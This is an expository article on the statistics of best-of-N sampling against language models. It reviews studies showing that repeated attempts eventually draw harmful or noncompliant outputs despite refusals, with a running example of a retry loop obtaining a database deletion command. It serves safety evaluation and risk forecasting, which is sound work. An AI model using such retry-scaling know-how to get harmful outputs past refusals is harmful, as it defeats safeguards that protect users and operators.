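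A high count of differently worded responses doesn't show that the attempts are independent, because in the sessions where p is 0, the model could phrase all 300 deferrals differently. To detect a shared cause, the developer needs the session and attempt number for each response, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of everything sent to the model, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. If the hash changes from one attempt to the next, the input includes earlier replies or has been reworded. The seed, temperature, cut-off settings, model version and stop reason also belong in the log. The stop reason helps to separate a classifier's block from a refusal the model wrote.

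The developer also has to spread the test over several sessions. One attempt in each of 300 sessions estimates the average p but can't show whether p differs between sessions, and 300 attempts in one session estimate p only for that session. A better test runs 20 sessions of 300 attempts each, with the commands disabled, and keeps sampling after the first non-refusal. If p is 1% in every session, about one of the 20 should contain only refusals. If p is 0 in half the sessions and 2% in the rest, about ten should contain only refusals, and the others should average six non-refusals each.

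Counting all 6,000 responses as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Broadwater treats repeated calls as independent but says this is an approximation, because shared model state, temporary server effects and rate limits could correlate their results.

Labeling errors can also look like randomness in the model, so it helps to keep the full text of every response. Larsen found that, among prompts whose five greedy answers were identical, the judge gave those answers mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. Sending the same text to the judge twice shows how many of the apparent non-refusals come from the judge.

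## Why does success averaged over many prompts grow as a power law?

Evaluators usually sample every prompt in a test set many times and report the average success rate at n attempts, rather than a rate for each prompt. This average is the expected share of prompts that succeed at least once in n attempts. It grows much more slowly with n than the single-prompt formula would suggest, often as a power law. As in the split sessions above, the formula fails because p varies, in this case from prompt to prompt.

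Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, described the curve for mathematics and programming problems, where a successful attempt is a correct answer and not a noncompliant one. For most tasks they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of a set of hard math problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000. For most models and tasks, the averages roughly fitted this relation, in which a and b are positive constants:

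−ln(average success rate at n attempts) ≈ a × n^(−b)

The power law fitted some curves badly, the worst being Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of problems written for a proof checker. The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit. Soon afterwards, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the same relation for attacks that repeatedly send leading models harmful requests.

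The negative logarithm of the success rate is 4.6 when the success rate is 1%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.105 at 90% and 0.010 at 99%. Once success is common, it nearly equals the failure rate, which is the probability that none of the n attempts succeeds (for a harmful request, that the model refuses all n times). So in the upper part of the curve, the failure rate falls roughly as n^(−b), a power law whose exponent b sets how fast it falls.

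Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a and b to part of the data from both studies. The last column of the table is 2^(1/b), the factor by which n has to grow to halve the negative logarithm.

| Model | Prompts | a | b | Growth in n that halves the negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | math problems | 8.026 | 0.194 | 36-fold |
| Pythia 160M | math problems | 6.591 | 0.280 | 12-fold |
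| Pythia 12B | math problems | 4.113 | 0.370 | 6.5-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | harmful requests | 6.296 | 0.256 | 15-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | harmful requests | 3.436 | 0.312 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o | harmful requests | 3.639 | 0.395 | 6-fold |
| GPT-4o Mini | harmful requests | 3.637 | 0.492 | 4-fold |

Among the seven Pythia models, b rises steadily with size, from 0.194 to 0.370. The values for harmful requests come from attacks on models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often those models grant a plain request. The fits are approximate. For Pythia 160M, the fitted constants give an average success rate of 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000, while the measured rates are 0.27% and 57%.

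### The puzzle

For a single prompt, the failure rate halves with every fixed number of extra attempts, which is 69 when p is 1%. Under the power law, each halving requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a fixed factor. With b at 0.3, the program needs ten times as many attempts to halve the failure rate once, and a hundred times as many to halve it twice.

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts the failure rate of a prompt with a p of 1% from 0.004% to about 10^(−44). The same step roughly halves an average failure rate that follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. It's odd that the average falls so slowly if every prompt's failure rate falls this quickly.

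Schaeffer and colleagues posed this puzzle and examined the prompts one by one. They used samples from seven Pythia models on 128 math problems, and the results of attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. In both datasets, the curve for each prompt fell exponentially with n. The average over prompts followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B.

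The plots of single prompts do little to test whether attempts are independent. The study estimated a prompt's success rate at n attempts from only the total number of recorded attempts and the number that succeeded. It used a standard formula for the chance that n attempts picked at random from the record include at least one success. Under this formula, the chance of no success falls nearly exponentially with n for any prompt with some successes, even if they all came in a single burst.

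Dependence between attempts hardly matters for the math problems, because Brown and colleagues drew the samples independently by design. For the harmful requests, sampling ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "independent attempts" is not fully correct for these requests, but they treat this as a minor correction that doesn't affect their theorems.

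### Prompts succeed in order of p

The average failure rate over a set of prompts is the average of (1 − p)^n, where p is each prompt's per-sample success rate and n is the number of attempts. To see why this average falls slowly as n grows, suppose four prompts have success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The table gives the probability that all n attempts fail.

| Attempts n | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
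|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 31.8% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 36.8% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.001% |

The failure rate in every column falls exponentially, but each column takes about ten times as many attempts to reach zero as the one to its left. At 1,000 attempts, the first two prompts have almost certainly succeeded, so nearly all of the average failure rate comes from the prompts with the smallest p. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the average declines steadily because the prompts' failure rates drop to near zero one after another. After that, only the last prompt still contributes, and the average falls exponentially with its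 failure rate.

After n attempts, nearly all prompts with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/n have succeeded, while few of those with p far below 1/n have. The average failure rate is therefore close to the share of prompts with p below about 1/n. How fast it falls depends on how quickly that share shrinks as n grows and 1/n approaches zero.

If the share of prompts with a p below x is proportional to x^b, then setting x to 1/n gives an average failure rate roughly proportional to n^(−b), which is the power law. The four prompts don't quite follow a power law, because each tenfold increase in n removes about one prompt rather than a constant proportion of those remaining. With b at 0.3, half of the prompts with a p below 0.1% must also have a p below 0.01%, and half of those must have a p below 0.001%.

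The density of prompts at x is the rate at which the share of prompts with p below x grows as x increases. When that share is proportional to x^b, the density is proportional to x^(b−1), so if b is below 1, prompts are packed more and more densely toward p = 0. All the fitted exponents in the table are below 0.5.

### The exact result

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this. They assume that f(p), the density of p over the set of prompts, behaves like C × p^(b−1) near p = 0, where C is a constant.

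1. The average failure rate at n attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^n × f(p) over all p from 0 to 1.
2. Prompts with a p above c/n contribute at most e^(−c) to it, because (1 − p)^n is never larger than e^(−np). If c grows like a large enough multiple of ln n, this contribution shrinks faster than n^(−b), so it drops out.
3. For the remaining prompts p is tiny, so (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), and f(p) is almost exactly C × p^(b−1).
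4. Now put u = np, which means that p = u/n. The powers of n come out of the integral and leave C × n^(−b), multiplied by the integral of u^(b−1) × e^(−u).
5. That last integral no longer contains n. It is a well-known function of b called the gamma function, written Γ(b), and Γ(1) is 1. The average failure rate is therefore close to C × Γ(b) × n^(−b).
6. When the failure rate is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of the success rate, so the negative logarithm follows the same power law.

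The sufficiency theorem states the conclusion for large n:

if f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) near p = 0, then −ln(average success rate at n attempts) ≈ C × Γ(b) × n^(−b)

The necessity theorem is the converse:

if −ln(average success rate at n attempts) ≈ A × n^(−b), then f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) × p^(b−1) near p = 0

Here ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Together, the theorems imply that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p behaves like a power law with exponent b − 1 near zero. Nothing else about the distribution affects the exponent, so b doesn't depend on how many prompts in the test set the model grants half the time, or one time in ten.

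The necessity theorem requires the density f(p) to be continuous near zero without wild oscillations, and no block of prompts may have a p of exactly zero. The second condition could matter in practice, because top-p and top-k cut-offs can produce exact zeros. If 5% of the prompts in a set had a p of zero, the average success rate would never pass 95%, and its negative logarithm would level off at about 0.05 instead of continuing to fall.

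The exponent b depends on how p is distributed near zero. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some upper limit, b is 1, as it is for any continuous density that is positive at zero. If p is the same for every prompt, or has a lower limit above zero, there is no power law and the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result with the same change of variable. Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already proposed a statistical model, based on memorization, in which a measure of loss falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

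Schaeffer and colleagues found that the measured values of p in both collections fitted a flexible family of distributions with a power law near zero, as the explanation requires. They had to add a parameter for the largest p, because in most cases even the easiest prompt succeeded in only 1% or 10% of attempts. For the Pythia models, the exponent implied by the fitted distribution was close to the one fitted directly to the average curve. The two exponents were less close for the harmful requests, and the researchers suspect this was because sampling stopped at the first success. Both exponents come from the same samples, so their agreement shows that the fitted distribution summarizes the data well, but not that it would hold for new prompts.

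The reason prompts are distributed like this is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that produces a neat pattern. If either is right, b depends on the set of prompts as well as the model, and it would change if an evaluator added a few dozen requests that the model almost never grants.

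### Three sets of requests with the same average

A beta distribution is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α / (α + β). Near zero, only the first factor matters, so the exponent of the power law is α.

Suppose that an evaluator assembles a large set of requests that a model should refuse, and that p varies over them according to Beta(1, 99). The mean of p is 1%, the same as in the database example. The density is 99 × (1 − p)^98, so the average failure rate is the integral of 99 × (1 − p)^(98+n), which works out exactly:

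average failure rate at n attempts = 99 / (99 + n)

The average failure rate is about 50% after 100 attempts and 9% after 1,000. With C = 99 and b = 1, the theorem's approximation is 99/n, which gives 9.9% after 1,000 attempts and is almost exact after 10,000.

The next table compares this set with two others whose mean p is also 1%. In one, every request has a p of 1%. In the other, p follows Beta(0.3, 29.7), whose exponent of 0.3 is closer to the measured exponents.

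| Attempts n | Every request at p = 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 49.7% | 64.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.0% | 34.4% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 0.98% | 17.4% |

The model refuses 99% of the time in each of these sets, so an evaluation that draws one output per request can't tell them apart. Ten draws per request barely separate them, but after 1,000 draws the average failure rate is 0.004% in one set and 34% in another.

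A program needs 459 attempts per request to bring the average failure rate down to 1% if every p is 1%, and 9,801 if p follows Beta(1, 99). This slower decline is good for the developer on average, but a request whose p is 1% is still almost certain to yield a noncompliant output within 1,000 attempts.

With the Beta(1, 99) set, the average success rate is 91% after 1,000 attempts per request, and another 1,000 attempts raise it only to about 95%. The first attempt succeeds for one request in 100, but after 1,000 attempts, the next one succeeds for only about one in 1,100 of the requests that the model has refused every time. This rate falls because the requests the model grants more readily have already succeeded and dropped out of the count, not because the model has changed.

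A model can therefore look resistant on average even when most requests have already yielded a noncompliant output. In the Beta(0.3, 29.7) set, the average success rate at 1,000 attempts is about 66%, but few requests have a rate close to that. The rate is above 90% for about half of the requests and below 10% for about a fifth.

Halving p for every request would do little to this average. As with a single prompt, it would only double the number of attempts needed to reach any given average, and with b at 0.3, doubling n changes the average only slightly. Halving every p in the Beta(0.3, 29.7) set would raise the average failure rate at 10,000 attempts from 17% to about 21% and leave b unchanged.

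Brown and colleagues noticed that the curves of models from the same family look like copies of one another, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale of attempts. The curves would look this way if every p differed by the same factor from one model to the next. The match can only be approximate, because an exact shift would leave b unchanged, and the fitted b nearly doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest.

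### Why Llama 3 8B did not follow the law

No power law fits the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The negative logarithm of that average fell faster than any power law would, and the average rose much more quickly than for the other models. The curves for individual prompts still had the usual exponential shape.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the Llama data having no requests with a p far below one in 10,000. Every one of the 159 requests succeeded at least once within the 10,000 attempts allowed. Without harder requests to keep the average failure rate up, it collapsed once the requests with the lowest p began to succeed. The last two rows of the four-prompt table show the same effect. Between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, the only remaining prompt succeeds and the average failure rate falls by a factor of thousands.

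Llama 3 8B was the easiest of these models to attack, but a poor fit to the power law doesn't by itself show that a model is weak. A model with a p of exactly 0.001% for every request would not follow the law either, and it would be far harder to attack than any model in the study. The missing tail of very low success rates also depends as much on the attacks as on the model. When Angell and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, 26% of them produced no harmful output in 10,000 samples, so such a tail may well exist for plain requests.

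Any finite list of prompts with positive rates has a smallest p. Once n is well above 1 divided by that p, the average failure rate must fall exponentially, both for the 128 math problems and for Llama's 159 requests. This doesn't apply to the theorems because they assume a continuous density that extends down to zero. For a real test set, the power law can only describe a range of n, and 10,000 samples per prompt reveal little about rates much below one in 10,000. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) caution that some datasets may not follow a power law, and they base their forecasts on the distribution of p instead of the shape of the average curve.

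## Does the power law hold for large numbers of attempts?

Two 2026 preprints depart from a fixed power law in different ways. In one, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially if even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of a harmful output. In the other, the exponent keeps rising slowly as n grows, and an eventual exponential decline results from testing too few prompts. Neither changes the formula for a single request. Both papers measure deliberate attacks and count an attempt as a success when an automated judge labels the output harmful.

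The two claims are easiest to compare through the local exponent, which is the percentage by which the average failure rate falls when n rises by 1% from a given value. Under a power law, it settles at the constant b. For a single prompt, it is about n × p, so it doubles whenever n doubles.

### A minimum rate for every prompt

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the same average of (1 − p)^n over prompts and add a parameter for the safest prompts. They write the highest refusal rate that any prompt approaches as e^(−μ). If μ is 0, some prompts come arbitrarily close to a refusal every time. If μ is 0.01, even the safest prompts have a p of about 1%. They also assume that the share of prompts whose refusal rate lies within a small fraction ε of the maximum is about c × ε^ν, where c and ν are constants. Then, for large n:

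average failure rate at n attempts ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × n^(−ν) × e^(−μn)

To prove this, they divide every prompt's refusal rate by the maximum rate, e^(−μ). The rescaled rates reach up to 1, so the average of their nth powers follows a power law, by nearly the same change of variable that Schaeffer and colleagues use. Undoing the division multiplies the average by e^(−μ) once per attempt, which gives the last factor. When μ is 0, that factor is 1, leaving only the power law with ν in place of b.

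A small minimum value of p can greatly reduce the average failure rate after many attempts. In the Beta(1, 99) set from the previous section, that rate was 9.0% after 1,000 attempts. If every refusal rate in the set is multiplied by 0.99, no request has a p below 1%, and the mean of p, as estimated by an evaluation with one draw per request, rises from 1% to about 2%. The average failure rate after 1,000 attempts is multiplied by 0.99^1,000, which reduces it to about 0.0004%.

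The exponential factor has little effect until n approaches 1/μ. If μ is 0.0001, it lowers the average failure rate by 1% at 100 attempts, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 attempts would probably report a power law.

Halder and colleagues looked for this pattern in one OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, and five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled up to 128 outputs at temperature 0.6 for each of 520 harmful requests, and tested some of the models on another 200.

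- Without an attack, the curves followed a power law.
- Under attack, GPT-Turbo-4.5 still stayed close to one.
- Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B fell much faster, and the paper reports the same trend for Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the safest prompts had estimated refusal rates close to 1 without an attack and about 0.9 under attack. With the attack, then, every prompt's p was about 10% or more, and μ was about 0.105. Across the open models, stronger attacks tended to raise both fitted constants, ν and μ.

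Halder and colleagues conclude that weaker models, but not stronger ones, switch to exponential decay under attack. Their evidence about stronger models comes from only one commercial model, which is weak support because the attack may have worked less well on that model. They also tested four other commercial models, but with one output per prompt at temperature 0, so those tests provide no evidence about large n.

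They also work through a model from physics, a spin glass (a magnetic material with disordered interactions), in which a magnetic field represents the attack. A weak field raises ν and leaves μ near zero, while a strong one produces exponential decay. So a single cause can produce both patterns in a system simple enough to solve. Language models may not work this way, since the evidence that they do is only a resemblance between curves.

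The measured range is short. If p were 10% for every prompt, fewer than one of the 520 requests would remain unbroken after 60 attempts, on average. Some curves flatten once the average failure rate reaches about 0.1%, which the researchers attribute to numerical limits in their code. Even without those limits, two runs over 520 requests couldn't measure a nonzero failure rate below 1 in 1,040, or about 0.1%.

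### An exponent that keeps rising

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats each prompt as having a barrier, E, that a harmful output must get over, so that the probability of a harmful output on one attempt is p = e^(−E). Each attempt uses a new variant of the prompt, so p is an average over variants. Across prompts, E is approximately normally distributed, which makes p approximately log-normal.

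Like a beta distribution, a log-normal one has no lowest rate, but its very hard prompts thin out faster than any power of p. The average failure curve therefore steepens without end. If m is the mean of the barriers and s their standard deviation, then for very large n:

local exponent ≈ (ln n − m) / s²

Each tenfold increase in n adds about the same amount to the exponent, and that amount is larger when the barriers are close together. The full formula has a correction at smaller n.

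*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, contains a theorem that covers two cases. One is the power-law case that Schaeffer and colleagues proved. In the other, the density near zero is no larger than a multiple of exp(−c/p^α), with c and α positive, and the average failure rate falls faster than any power of n. The log-normal density lies between these cases. It vanishes faster than any power of p but more slowly than exp(−c/p^α), so the curve bends away from a power law only gradually. The minimum rate in Halder and colleagues' formula is an extreme instance of the second case, because no prompts lie below it.

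Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests with only two of them, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. The paper reports that the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

Those headline figures can only belong to the 3B model, and they are weaker evidence than they look. Under any distribution of p, including one with an exact power law, the local exponent starts near n times the average p and rises before it settles. The 3B model's average p was 4.4%, so its exponent had to be about 0.1 at n = 2. According to Biroli's own analysis, the single hardest request begins to dominate the 3B curve by about 111 attempts, so the top of the range is hard to attribute to the log-normal law.

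The 7B model is a better test because no single request accounted for more than half of its average failure rate before 5,000 attempts. The table compares its measured local exponent with calculations from Biroli's approximate formula, using the constants fitted to this model, and from a beta distribution chosen to match the measured values at 30 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts n | Measured | Log-normal formula | Matched beta distribution |
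|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.61 |

The measured exponent passes the level at which the beta distribution's exponent flattens out, so a fixed exponent doesn't describe this model up to 3,000 attempts. But the measured exponent rises more slowly than the log-normal formula predicts. The formula matches much more closely when a stricter judge model labels the outputs. The measured exponent then goes from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range, and the log-normal formula fitted to those labels gives 0.13 to 0.63.

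Biroli also fitted the law's constants on 100 variants of each request, used them to predict the average failure rate at up to 10,000 attempts, and compared the predictions with the rates measured in the long run. Across both Qwen models and three ways of labeling the outputs, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23. The beta-based method of *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.9, and a plain power law by 1.4 to 20.

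The prediction from 100 attempts to 10,000 was based on 300 outputs for each of the 100 variants. That is 30,000 outputs per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The test shows that rates measured on 100 variants carry over to thousands of new ones.

Biroli fitted the law on a random half of the 400 requests and used it to predict the other half. The typical error stayed below a factor of 1.2 with the two stricter sets of labels, but it was nearly a factor of 3 for the 3B model with the more lenient judge, because one or two requests determined the end of the curve.

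### Why a finite set must end in an exponential

Both Qwen curves follow the log-normal law at first but depart from it if the run is long enough, and the 3B curve visibly turns exponential. Biroli argues that this happens with any model and any test set.

Take a test set with just three requests, whose per-sample rates are 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The average failure rate is

(0.99^n + 0.995^n + 0.998^n) / 3

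Taking the largest term outside the bracket gives

(0.998^n / 3) × [1 + (0.995/0.998)^n + (0.99/0.998)^n]

Both fractions in the bracket are below 1, so their powers shrink toward zero as n grows. This leaves only 0.998^n / 3, the exponential term from the hardest request.

| Attempts n | Average failure rate | Share due to the hardest request | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 33% | 0.01 |
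| 100 | 59.7% | 46% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 95% | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.61% | 99.8% | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.08% | 99.99% | 6.0 |

For large n, the local exponent grows in proportion to n. The same derivation applies to any finite set of requests with positive rates, even a set drawn from a population that follows a perfect power law.

The hardest request takes over at roughly n = 1/p, where p is that request's value, which gives the 111 attempts for the 3B model with the lenient judge. With the stricter judge, this happens beyond the 10,000 attempts of the long run, near 20,000 according to the fitted law. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and recomputed the curve, each subset followed the law until its own hardest request took over, which happened later in larger subsets.

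Halder and colleagues' formula already covers a finite set of distinct rates, with ν = 0, c equal to 1 divided by the number of requests, and μ given by the smallest p. The two papers are therefore mathematically consistent, but they differ on whether μ stays above zero as the set of requests grows without limit, which can't be determined from 520 requests.

A positive fitted μ doesn't settle the question either. With the constants for the 3B model, Biroli's formula gives a local exponent of about 0.5 at 10 attempts, 1.6 at 50 and 2.8 at 128. The distribution behind that formula has no minimum rate, but its exponent rises almost linearly with the number of attempts, so fitting Halder and colleagues' formula over 128 attempts would return a positive μ.

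The log-normal account can also explain why stronger attacks look more exponential. When Biroli strengthened the attack on the 3B model, raising its median rate per attempt from 0.1% to 4.5%, the fitted standard deviation of the barriers fell from 1.60 to 0.54. Barriers that are closer together make the exponent rise faster. This may not explain Halder and colleagues' results, however, because Biroli says the barrier model doesn't describe the kind of attack they used, and neither paper includes the other's experiment.

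### What would separate the two readings

Sampling the same requests more often can't show whether prompts have a minimum rate, because the curve for any finite set eventually becomes exponential either way. The evaluator has to add requests from the same source and see where the curve changes from a power law to an exponential. If every prompt has a minimum rate, that point stops moving once the set is large enough, and the fitted μ settles at a positive value. If there is no minimum, larger sets keep including harder requests, so the change happens at larger n and μ drifts toward zero. Each added request also needs enough attempts to estimate its p, so the total number of samples grows with both the number of requests and the attempts per request.

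How far the turning point should move depends on the model. The table gives estimates of 1/p for the hardest request in a typical set, calculated from Biroli's fitted constants.

| Requests in the set | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 110 | about 14,000 |
| 4,000 | about 150 | about 44,000 |
| 40,000 | about 210 | about 120,000 |

With a hundred times as many requests, the exponential phase should start after almost nine times as many attempts for the 7B model, but only twice as many for the 3B model. An evaluator could easily take the smaller shift as a sign of a minimum rate. The test therefore needs a model whose requests differ widely in difficulty, and Biroli's results suggest that weaker attacks produce such differences. Plain requests, which a retry loop sends, may differ even more. The only evidence on them in either paper is Halder and colleagues' baseline,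 which stops at 128 attempts.

The judge's mistakes can also make a model appear to have a minimum success rate when it doesn't. Biroli labeled 500 of the 3B model's outputs by hand and estimated that only 14% of the outputs flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 outputs that the lenient judge alone flagged were harmful. The lenient judge flagged about 1.4% of the outputs for those requests, nearly all of them wrongly, so the early exponential phase of the 3B model mostly reflects the judge's mistakes.

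Halder and colleagues relied on one 7-billion-parameter judge for their scaling curves and report no such hand check. The judge would need a false-alarm rate of 10% to explain the minimum they found for Llama 3.2 3B. Refusal rates without an attack were nearly perfect, so a false-alarm rate that high is unlikely for ordinary refusals, but it could still occur for the less coherent outputs that attacks can produce. Any larger test would need a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the smallest p in the set, or people to check the flagged outputs for the hardest requests.

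The age and size of the models also limit both sets of results. Biroli's models date from 2024, and running the experiment on frontier models was too expensive and against the providers' terms of service. Biroli's preprint appeared only in September 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the measurements.

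## Can the risk at thousands of attempts be predicted from a few?

Suppose the developer of the database pipeline tests the prompt 100 times before launch, with the commands disabled, and the model defers every time. This would happen if p were zero, but it would also happen about one time in 20 if p were 3%. At 3%, a loop of up to 100 attempts gets the deletion command about 95% of the time.

### What a clean test rules out

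If a test draws m outputs, the chance that none of them is noncompliant is (1 − p)^m. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence rejects every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For m = 100, the exact limit is 2.95%.

If a test of m draws produces no noncompliant output, the highest p still plausible at 95% confidence is one at which m further draws would include a noncompliant output 95% of the time. A clean test therefore gives almost no assurance about a loop of the same length. To be 95% confident that a loop of 100 attempts succeeds less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 29,800 deferrals in a row, which would take 17 hours at two seconds per call. A loop of 1,000 attempts requires about 298,000 deferrals, which would take a week.

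The limit is weaker still if the judge misses some noncompliant outputs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the success rate an automated judge reports can be higher or lower than the true one. If the judge catches only half of the noncompliant outputs, the test limits p/2 rather than p, so p could be almost 6% even after 100 draws in which the judge flags nothing.

Some software also reports a clean test as a certainty. The bootstrap, a common way to compute an error range, resamples the observed results, so a test with no successes gets a range from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calls such a range degenerate and gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead. (This is the limit for 100 clean trials when the 5% allowance is split between the two ends of the range.)

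Published results should be read the same way. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one draw, the average rate over similar scenarios could still be 2.3%. That average could come from a few scenarios in which the attack usually works.

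### Borrowing information from other prompts

The limit is loose because it ignores results from other prompts. An evaluator who has sampled a set of prompts knows how p varies across the set, which helps in estimating p for the prompts that produced only refusals.

The simplest forecast estimates each prompt's p as the share of its test draws that were noncompliant, puts that share into the retry formula and averages the results over prompts. A prompt with a true p of 0.1% produces only refusals in 100 draws about 90% of the time. The forecast then sets its p to zero and predicts no success at any number of attempts, although the true success rate at 1,000 attempts is 63%. So the forecast is usually too low.

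In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues propose SABER, which estimates the distribution of p instead. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, and it works in three steps.

1. Draw m outputs for each prompt and count the noncompliant ones, k.
2. Find the parameters α and β that make the observed counts most probable. If p comes from a beta distribution and k then comes from m independent draws, k follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, which has an explicit formula. Fitting it to the counts takes account of the fact that k/m is only a rough estimate of p, and a count of zero causes no trouble.
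3. Use the fitted α to extend the average failure rate from m attempts to n attempts.

The last step relies on the power law that a beta distribution produces for large n, with α as the exponent:

failure rate at n ≈ failure rate at m × (m/n)^α

The Beta(0.3, 29.7) set from the earlier tables has an average failure rate of 64.1% after 100 attempts. For ten times as many attempts, the shortcut multiplies that rate by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, which predicts 32.1% at 1,000 attempts. The exact value is 34.4%. The two differ because the curve doesn't yet closely follow its power law at 100 attempts. The paper gives a correction that adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both attempt counts, m and n, and with it the forecast matches the exact value.

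The fitted distribution can also be used to estimate the risk for a single prompt. If the database prompt came from this set and the model had deferred 100 times in a row, the updated distribution for the prompt's p would be Beta(0.3, 129.7). The chance of getting the command within the next 1,000 attempts would be about 48%. The simple forecast gives 0%, while the largest p consistent with the clean test makes success practically certain. Narrowing that range depends entirely on the assumption about where the prompt came from, and a developer rarely knows whether a new prompt resembles the ones in the test set.

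SABER needs some noncompliant outputs. If every prompt in the set has a count of zero, the best fit is an α of zero, which would mean that no prompt ever succeeds. The evaluator then has only the 3/m limit to use.

### How good the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), and two judges. They drew 10,000 outputs per request in each combination. They then used only 100 of those outputs per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data.

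SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The abstract also gives 1.66, which matches the average of the errors listed for the 12 combinations, but the paper's introduction gives 1.25 for what seems to be the same comparison. Another passage gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the simple forecast, with the same number of draws and attempts. SABER's advantage is large on any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

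The averages make the method look a little more accurate than it is. In one combination both forecasts were exactly right, because every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts. An error in percentage points also looks small when success is nearly certain. In one case SABER predicted 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%. The forecast was off by only about a quarter of a point, but it put the failure rate about ten times too high.

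For a developer, the more serious limitation is that these attacks worked on most requests in the test, with measured success rates above 72% at 1,000 attempts in all 12 combinations. By contrast, a forecast for a pipeline that sends plain requests to a model that almost always refuses would start from very few noncompliant outputs. The test's forecasts also extend to only ten times as many attempts as the data, whereas Biroli's test of the method, in the previous section, went up to 10,000 attempts.

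SABER also tended to underestimate the risk, predicting too little success in nine of the 12 combinations and too much in two. Feng and colleagues list this bias as a problem still to be solved. The beta distribution passed their check of fit in nine combinations. In the others, many requests had a p near zero or near one, a pattern they suspect a single beta distribution can't represent. *Depth, Not Breadth* had the same problem with its own data and had to add a separate group of requests with a p of exactly zero before applying the method.

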